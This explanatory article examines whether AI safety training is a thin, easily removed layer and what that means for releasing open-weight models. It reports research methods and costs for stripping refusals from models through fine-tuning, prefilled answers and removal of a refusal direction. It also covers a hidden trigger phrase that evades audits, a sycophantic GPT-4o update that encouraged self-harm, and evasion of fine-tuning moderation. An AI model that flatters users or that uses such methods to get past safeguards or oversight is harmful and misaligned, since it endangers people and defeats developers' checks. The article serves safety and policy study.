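# The thin-layer view of AI alignment and the debate over open-weight models

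## Open weights, training stages and safeguards

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude series, stay on their developers' servers, and users can reach them only through an app or a programming interface. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Much of the disagreement rests on the belief that safety training, which makes a language model refuse to help with a bomb or a cyberattack, is a thin layer applied at the end, and that anyone who has the weights can remove it at little cost. Whether this belief is right depends on how developers build a model and where its safeguards are.

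### Weights and release

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. A weight is a number that sets the strength of the connection between two units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than a hundred experts contributed, explains that training adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. The weights store what the model has learned. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). At one byte each, they would take up about three terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive.

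Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a person who downloads its weights gets it for free. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 still takes a server full of expensive chips. However, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding in *Open-weight models*, a running list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

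Access to AI models ranges from closed to open in several steps. Some models are used only inside the company that developed them. Others are available through an app, an interface that lets outside software send requests, or a service that also lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on a small dataset of their own) while the developer keeps the weights. Bengio and colleagues count all of these as closed. Models whose weights the public can download differ in whether the training data and code are also released, and in what the licence forbids.

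"Open-weight" is a more accurate term than "open source" for most of these models, because developers release the weights but usually not the information about training data that the standard definition of open source asks for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that risk depends on who can technically get at the weights, not on the licence. It cites Meta's Llama models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited military use.

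Nobody can recall weights after publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI withdrew it for everyone by restoring the previous version. Had testers found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and hoped that users would switch. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take down a model's page, which stops many casual users from getting the model but doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

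The same lack of central control makes open weights useful. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to a supplier, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model to their language when no company would do it for them. Outside researchers can also study the internals of a near-frontier model, as several groups did with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

### The stages of training

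Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and clean it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in this text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Current models train on trillions of tokens, and a run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model, called a base model, has absorbed much about chemistry, law and programming, but it is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of an answer, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

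Few developers disclose how much data each training stage uses. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does, and it published its OLMo 2 models in late 2024 together with their training data. The institute pretrained the 13-billion-parameter version on about 5 trillion tokens. The model then went through midtraining, a shorter stage on selected material, in runs of 100 to 300 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics, academic writing and worked questions and answers. The term "midtraining" is fairly new and what it covers varies, and some developers treat the same step as the end of pretraining.

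Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples of good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, used around 13,000 prompts for this. OLMo 2 used around 940,000 examples. More than a tenth of them dealt with safety, and many of those paired a harmful request with a refusal. Even if the examples averaged a thousand tokens each, the whole set would contain less than a billion tokens, or about one five-thousandth of the pretraining text.

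Preference training or reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes its own answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the better ones. Human raters or another model may judge which answer is better. In mathematics and programming, software can check the result. Developers reinforce refusals at this stage too. The datasets range from tens of thousands of prompts to several hundred thousand compared pairs of answers.

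Post-training used to cost far less than pretraining, just as it used far less data. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, an open model released in December 2024, while DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of pretraining at more than $5 million. That ratio is probably a poor guide to newer models. In reinforcement learning, a model may write many long attempts at every prompt, so even a short list of prompts can require a lot of computing. Bengio and colleagues also find that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Post-training as a whole is therefore no longer clearly small, though the part that teaches refusal may still be.

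Anyone with the weights can add a further stage of fine-tuning, and a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources this requires. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged, trains two narrow matrices *B* and *A*, and adds their product, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the narrow dimension of *B* and *A*) of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. As a result, many smaller models can be fine-tuned on a single graphics card.

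### Three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from causing harm. The most familiar are refusals, which post-training puts into the weights. A model that has learned not to explain how to culture a pathogen may well have had the relevant papers in its pretraining data.

A developer can also try to keep the knowledge itself out of the weights by removing the relevant documents before training. Doing this early matters, according to Casper and colleagues, because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and researchers have found it hard to remove later.

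Moonshot tried a version of this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The company told the press that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from training before the open release. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and Kimi K3 33.3%. The cuts lowered the score, but the released model was still far better at breaking into software than its predecessor. Casper and colleagues had listed this difficulty as an open question, since offensive hacking and defensive security draw on much the same skills, and a developer who wants a strong programming model cannot remove one without damaging the other. Knowledge of a few dangerous pathogens may be easier to separate from the other knowledge a model needs.

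Finally, some safeguards are outside the weights. Developers of closed models filter what users type and what the model answers, check who their customers are, watch accounts for signs of misuse and ban offenders. A developer can publish its filters alongside an open model, and many honest users will be glad to have them.

Anyone who downloads the weights can leave filters and monitoring switched off. The filter is a separate program, and there is no account to monitor because the model runs on the downloader's own machine. Refusals are built into the weights, so removing them takes deliberate tampering, usually a little inexpensive fine-tuning. Adding knowledge that the model lacks takes more work, since the downloader has to find the material and either teach it to the model or supply it in each prompt. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard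 in any model. If they are right, the practical aim is to make tampering difficult. Researchers call this difficulty a model's tamper resistance, and usually measure it by the training steps, tokens or money needed to undo a safeguard.

### The thin-layer view

The thin-layer view is the belief that alignment, meaning the training that makes a model behave as its developer intends, is a small, late and easily removed change to a model that otherwise stays as pretraining left it. The proportions of the training data make this seem plausible, since pretraining uses trillions of tokens and alignment training a few hundred thousand examples, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal. Later training can also change capabilities a great deal, as shown by Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built by adding much more training on top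 of Kimi K3. The view matters to release policy because, if it is right, a developer that publishes a model with refusals has in effect also published the same model without them, and a government that tests only the version with refusals learns little about what a determined user will be running a week later. A regulator would then need to ask what the model can do without its refusals, and whether it is acceptable for that to be permanently available. If instead some safeguards go deeper, a developer might be able to publish certain models that would otherwise be too dangerous.

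### Open and closed models in late 2026

The strongest open models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open and closed models on December 3, 2026, using an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

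These figures depend on when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grows by a day each day until the next strong open release. Averages are steadier. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer.

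How open models compare with closed ones also depends on the test. Amazon (2026) published Ergo's results on December 1 next to those of its rivals. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and beat every closed model in the comparison, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's own programming tasks, which the company keeps out of its training data, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6. On a set of very long tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and Ergo 20.5. Amazon has an interest in making Ergo look better than Kimi, but none in flattering Anthropic, so the wide lead of the closed models is probably real. Still, both open models beat GPT-5.5 on the private tasks, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only that April, so the open models may be only a short time behind despite the large gap in scores.

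The lag in hacking is more relevant to the argument about dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and put it 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills. Earlier open models had been 6 to 10 months behind. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. All three measurements came before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

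## What it means to call alignment a thin layer

Writing on AI safety often treats four claims as one: that a developer needs little data to align a model, that alignment changes only the start of an answer, that it leaves the model's underlying abilities unchanged, and that anyone with the weights can easily undo it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) worry in a single sentence that safety training may be shallow, fragile and without much effect on underlying capabilities. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists findings about style, early tokens and small internal changes as support for one hypothesis. But the four claims come from different experiments, and the first three could all be true of a model whose safeguards were hard to remove.

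### Little data

The claim about data goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align it.

To test this, the team took a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta and fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with answers, about 750,000 tokens. They picked 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of five other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases,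 Google's Bard's in 58%, and those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65%.

"Alignment" in this paper means turning a text predictor into a useful assistant. Safety was a minor part of it. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model declining a request, fully or in part. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implied. The paper that gave the idea its name therefore offers little evidence about refusals, and that evidence suggests that 13 examples were too few.

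Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the broader claim. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples and scored them on tests with right and wrong answers. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), with no early plateau. On mathematics and multi-step questions, formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

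Raghavendra and colleagues also found a problem with LIMA's method of evaluation. A model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-tuned model's 0.24%. Preference votes can reward an answer for sounding like a chatbot. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

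The most thorough recent assessment tries to rescue it by making it precise. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task *T* at performance level *δ* as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

*C*(*T*, *δ*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ *δ* }

They then define a second quantity, *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*), in which the program may also use a model's weights *θ*. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes the remaining program very short for many hard tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the team looked for short ones and reported their lengths as upper limits. The programs contained compressed training examples, small sets of extra weights, or prompts.

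Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, roughly the size of a short paragraph, raised the score of the largest, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to 72.2%. On this account, the critics' results are unsurprising, because a short program can produce decent performance while the last few points require a much longer one. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, performance in mathematics levelled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes, about the size of the model itself. After ordinary post-training, a program of about a kilobyte came close to the best score, but the developers had included training data for these tests in post-training, which may explain part of the drop in program size.

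The hypothesis is therefore fairly accurate about where abilities come from. The claim that post-training adds only style is weak, and weaker now that developers get much of their progress from post-training. The hypothesis also has little to do with safety as such. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and they write "adapted" rather than "aligned" to avoid implying that their results are about safety.

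### A few tokens deep

When a chat model refuses a request, it nearly always uses the same words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They suspected that safety training had done little beyond making these openings likely, so they tested base models by making them start their answers with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give instructions.

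The main measurement compares the aligned model with its base model one token at a time. Both receive the same harmful request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the same harmful answer, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the aligned model's distribution and *q* the base model's, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is the sum over all tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)], which is zero when the distributions are identical. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high at the first few positions and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

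Training might stop there because the probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Pushing the first factor close to zero makes the product close to zero, even if the second factor stays at one, so training that evaluates only complete answers gains little from changing the later tokens. Human writers also don't produce training examples in which an assistant begins to explain a crime and then stops, and a model that always opens with a refusal is never penalised for what it would have written otherwise.

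The weakness shows when something gets the model past the opening of its answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first forty. After Qi and colleagues trained it further on 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, the rates dropped to 2.8% and 4.5%, with little loss of usefulness.

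Token depth depends on how a developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, at positions 20 to 100 of an answer, a staged training method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly on average as standard preference training.

Depth in this sense does not, however, protect against tampering. The deepened Llama model's safeguards held up better when users fine-tuned it on harmless data, but harmful data still broke them, though less completely in several cases. When Qi and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that penalises changes to the first five tokens, harmful data raised the rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, against 88.9% without the penalty. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could use this method, but someone with a private copy of the weights would leave out the penalty.

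### Unchanged abilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied how fine-tuning affects an ability a model already has. They used very small models so they could know exactly what each one had learned. They pretrained one model to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*, using strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting the *a*'s and adding one.

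The fine-tuned model appears to have kept its original ability, *f*, and learned an added step, *g*, so that it computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). Jain and colleagues call *g* a wrapper. Removing between 5 and 15 neurons was enough to bring back the old behaviour. They use "revival" to mean that a little more training makes the model use *f* directly again.

They repeated the test on somewhat more realistic models that write short children's stories. These models had learned to write plot twists, and the team fine-tuned them to stop. A comparison model had never seen a twist in pretraining. In one version of the experiment, both kinds of model began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the rate was 56% for the model that had once known how to write them and 31% for the comparison model. After 3,000 steps, the rates were 75% and 81%. The old ability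 made relearning faster, but the advantage disappeared with enough training.

Counting letters and writing children's stories are very different from chemistry, and even in these experiments stronger fine-tuning sometimes changed more than a wrapper. Full-sized models provide better evidence for one part of the claim. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions by swapping internal states between true and false statements and seeing which swaps changed the model's verdict. This shows roughly where a model stores a fact. In the Llama 3.1 family, the maps of these locations for base and post-trained models correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Internal states from the base model still worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse swap often failed, so post-training had added something new.

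The word "layer" can also mislead, because it suggests a change near the end of the model's processing. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether six open-weight models could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones. Simple classifiers could identify the source from the models' internal states, both before and after post-training. The models' own answers were poor, and post-training on average made them worse. In the two models whose developers had published a checkpoint after every training stage, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. Laubrock concludes that the way these models represent a text fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but that the change in how they use that representation extends well beyond the final processing steps.

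### Which claims imply which

Calling alignment easy to undo means that its tamper resistance is low. Most published measurements support this for refusals. But the other three claims can be true even when alignment is hard to undo.

If 1,000 examples turn a base model into an assistant, turning it back may take more or fewer, because training need not be equally easy in both directions. Some researchers argue that models return towards their pretraining more readily than they move away from it, a property they call elasticity. The imbalance can also favour the developer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered documents related to biological threats out of a training set, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The models trained on the filtered data then resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such material.

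The size of a change is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A safe's combination is only a few digits long but can take days to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the data and computing used to find it, so a low figure shows that a short change exists, but not that an outsider could find it quickly. For refusals, the search has so far been easy in experiments on particular models, but that could change with a different kind of training.

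Token depth also doesn't determine how hard alignment is to remove. The deepened Llama model was no longer shallow, but harmful fine-tuning still undid its alignment. A shallow model could in principle resist fine-tuning if someone found a way to lock in its first few tokens, even outside the developer's control.

If a few dozen examples are enough to make a model explain a difficult subject such as virology, the model must already have known most of it, because so few examples could not have taught it. Quick recovery of a complex ability is therefore good evidence that alignment is a thin layer over intact abilities. The reverse inference is weaker, because although an intact ability makes quick recovery likely, since the user has nothing new to teach, the time it takes also depends on how firmly training has blocked the ability.

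### Refusals, knowledge and values

This leaves open what is supposed to be thin. A refusal is a model's response to a certain kind of request. Knowledge is what the model can state or use. Values and character are dispositions that show across many situations, including when nobody has asked for anything obviously harmful. Evidence that one of these is easy to remove doesn't show that the others are.

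Several studies separate recognising harm from refusing. A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a particular direction in the space of possible states. They can shift the state along that direction to see what changes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that shifting it along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while shifting it along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of the instruction. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation in five model families. Recognition may also last longer than refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signs that a model recognises harm grew clearer as a harmful answer got longer, though they were easy to detect only at the tokens that mark the start of the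 assistant's turn.

Post-training also seems to affect a model's representations of truth and refusal differently. Du and colleagues found that the direction for truth and falsehood was much the same in base and post-trained models, while the refusal direction differed.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined moral judgement in models without refusals. Removing the refusal direction from an OLMo model cut its refusal rate on borderline and harmful requests from 25% to zero. Its score on 48 moral dilemmas with fixed choices hardly moved (0.73 against 0.75), and its internal states still distinguished moral topics perfectly. Refusals, then, are not the same as moral understanding. The result isn't very reassuring, however, because whatever the model understood about right and wrong did not stop it from complying. Multiple-choice questions barely test whether a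 model's values affect what it does, which they must do to protect anyone.

Removing refusals also seems to change a model's other dispositions a little, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave a betting task to ordinary models and to "uncensored" versions with the refusal direction deleted. The ordinary models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so the deletion should have made no difference. Yet compared with the originals, the uncensored version of Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and that of Alibaba's Qwen 7.4 points more often. Gemma also became less confident, while Qwen became more confident.

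*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that such studies support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, meaning handled by a small part of the model, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter attached at the end.

### Three imagined models

Suppose a user has downloaded three models and wants help with a dangerous pathogen. All three decline when asked.

One of the models was pretrained on the relevant papers and has learned to refuse, as the thin-layer view assumes. The refusal probably depends on the first few words of the answer, and on current evidence a little fine-tuning will remove it. A developer could make the refusal extend past those words, which would help against clever prompts, but the model would still have the knowledge, and anyone who got past the refusal could obtain it.

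Another model has never seen the papers. The user can remove its refusals just as easily but will gain much less, because it has no hidden ability to revive. In the terms of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the weights do little to shorten the program that the user needs. O'Brien and colleagues found, however, that their filtered models could still use dangerous facts when someone put them in the prompt. A model may also infer what its developer left out. Li and colleagues trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects, removing every text that explained how to cause a harmful effect but keeping the texts on side effects. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model still answered 43.2% of the forbidden questions, since a model that knows that a drug causes heart failure can often also answer which drug would cause it. Removing the texts on side effects as well brought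 the figure close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

The last model knows everything the first one does, but its training has given it a settled disposition not to help people cause harm. In ordinary tests it looks identical to the refusing model. The two should differ when no stock refusal applies, for example when the user splits the project into steps that each look innocent, or when an answer has already started. The refusing model would carry on, while the disposed one might notice where the work was heading and stop, or give less help than it could. The model's knowledge is no evidence against such a disposition, because a person who knows how to poison someone may still be very unlikely to do it. But since the model already knows the virology, the user would only have to change its inclination, and the experiments on refusals don't establish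 how hard that would be.

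## How easily refusals are removed

In October and November 2023, four research teams reported that a little fine-tuning could make a safety-trained chat model answer almost any harmful request. Within months, people were citing the teams' figures in policy debates. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later studies have found the same weakness in newer ones.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, needed the fewest fine-tuning examples. They tested models on 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20 and raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the open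 model Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%.

The developers had trained these refusals with thousands of examples or more. Qi and colleagues inferred from this imbalance that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model", an early statement of the thin-layer view.

Other teams found the same effect in more models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, removed refusals from eight open models by five organisations, using 100 examples and an hour on one graphics processor. They tested the models on questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, none of which appeared in the training examples. The examples were all single questions in English, but the modified models also complied in longer conversations and in languages such as French and Chinese. Fine-tuning had evidently weakened a general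 tendency to refuse, since a hundred examples could not have covered all these cases individually.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed nearly all refusals from the most capable open model of the time for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%, and the modified one refused five. Scores rose from 62% to 63% on a test of general knowledge and from 82% to 83% on a test of common sense, so these tests detected no loss of ability. The team kept the modified model and the training data private. They advised developers to assess what fine-tuning could do to a model before deciding whether to publish its weights.

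Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi and colleagues also trained both models on popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32%, depending on the collection, and that of the Llama model rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%. Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the rest. The researchers suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. A company that adapts a model into a tutor for schoolchildren could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

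### Closed models with a fine-tuning service

Keeping the weights on OpenAI's servers did not protect the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo or of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 for *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, in collaboration with OpenAI, which did not yet offer GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. Fine-tuning on 340 examples raised the share of 59 harmful requests that GPT-4 answered from 6.8% to 94.9%. The researchers estimated that repeating the work would cost under $245, most of it for writing the requests. GPT-4's score fell from 82.0% to 81.3% on a general knowledge test and from 37% to 35% on school mathematics.

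A company that runs a fine-tuning service can inspect what its customers upload, but in 2023 this helped little. OpenAI's checks flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. Stricter checks would have caught those, but another set of ten examples, with no openly harmful content, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools the team tried flagged them. Adding refusals to the customer's training data helped more, reducing the rate in one test from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%.

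Testing a customer's model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior if the auditor doesn't know the phrase that triggers it. The team trained one model that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of requests in an ordinary test, but to 63.3% when the requests contained a secret phrase.

In January 2024, members of the same team presented these results to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a briefing published by Stanford University (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024). They argued that a closed model with a fine-tuning service poses risks similar to those of an open model, and advised governments to focus more on how people use models and less on whether the weights are public.

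The comparison holds for refusals, which were removed from both kinds of model, but it is too strong as a claim about overall risk. A company that hosts its model, unlike the publisher of an open one, still has safeguards outside the model and can fix weaknesses later. OpenAI added protections after Zhan and colleagues disclosed their results, and these made the refusals harder to remove, although the original training examples still got through. Henderson and colleagues themselves acknowledge that closed models may prove easier to protect in future.

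### From hours to minutes

According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing a model's safety training took hundreds of hours on a graphics processor in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It took one minute for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and half an hour for the 70-billion-parameter version. Even with slower, standard methods, it cost less than $0.50 for the smaller model and less than $2.50 for the larger one.

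The changes also fit into a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the model. Once one person has made the file, everyone else can use it for free. The price of removing refusals is therefore no longer a good guide to how many people could end up with a model that doesn't refuse. It is more useful to ask whether any model resists the removal, and how much of its ability remains afterward.

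*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic study of how easily refusals can be removed. The researchers tampered with 21 open models in nine ways, including fine-tuning on harmless data, and tried many variants of each. A separate program scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. To exclude models that the tampering had broken, the researchers counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a demanding general knowledge test.

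Every model had at least one such version that scored above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Tampering accounts for only part of these scores, because some models refused little to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 0.64 before tampering. Most of the models were small, but in preliminary tests a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter one 0.93, so size by itself seems to offer no protection.

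The study also compared base models with their post-trained versions. After tampering, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored at most 0.89 and the post-trained version 0.85. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions were slightly more harmful instead. They refused about as often as the base models but apparently gave better answers, so post-training may have made them more useful to a malicious user. In both families, post-training made little difference once someone had tampered with the model. This strongly supports the thin-layer view for refusals.

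Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, looked at what the refusals had been holding back. They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

Compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. Accuracy is its score on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge, for instance in biology. The safety gap is how much the product of compliance and accuracy changes when someone removes the safeguards.

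In the Llama 3 family, most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while modified models complied with up to 95%. The modification hardly changed accuracy, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). The gap between the original and modified models therefore widened as models grew. Testing only the released models would not have revealed this, because with refusals in place most of them looked about equally safe regardless of size.

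Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute agrees with the academic studies about refusals. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that people can remove an open model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, and recommends that auditors get full access to the weights so they can measure the worst case.

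### Modified models in circulation

Many people outside research labs have also removed models' safeguards. Casper (2025) estimated in a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that users had deliberately trained to lack safeguards, based on a search of the site for two words that commonly label such models.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used a longer list of search terms and found 8,608 model pages as of September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found more than 11,000 such models by tracing how models on the site derive from one another and from harmful datasets. This method can find models that have no telltale label.

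These counts are inexact because searches by label miss modified models with ordinary names. They can also include models that were not modified to refuse less. Sokhansanj's search terms, for example, included "roleplay", which many people use for ordinary fiction. To check the labels, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance did not depend on size, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

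The download figure may also overstate the number of users, since one person can download the same model many times. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular unmodified model, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the modified models combined. The modified models made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the site.

Twenty accounts, most of which seem to belong to individuals or small teams, uploaded the models that received about 86% of the downloads. Hugging Face could therefore make these models much harder to find by acting against a small number of users.

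### Refusals that resist fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In ordinary safety training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model behaves well and stops there. In tamper-resistant fine-tuning, the developer also prepares for what someone else may do to the weights later. A common approach is to simulate an attack during training. If *θ* stands for the model's weights and *θ*′ for the weights after a short simulated attack, training tries to minimise

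*L*(*θ*) + *λR*(*θ*′)

Here *L* is low when the released model is safe and useful, *R* is low when the attack has failed, and *λ* sets how much weight *R* gets. The developer can define failure as the attacked model still refusing, or as it answering but having lost too much general ability to be useful.

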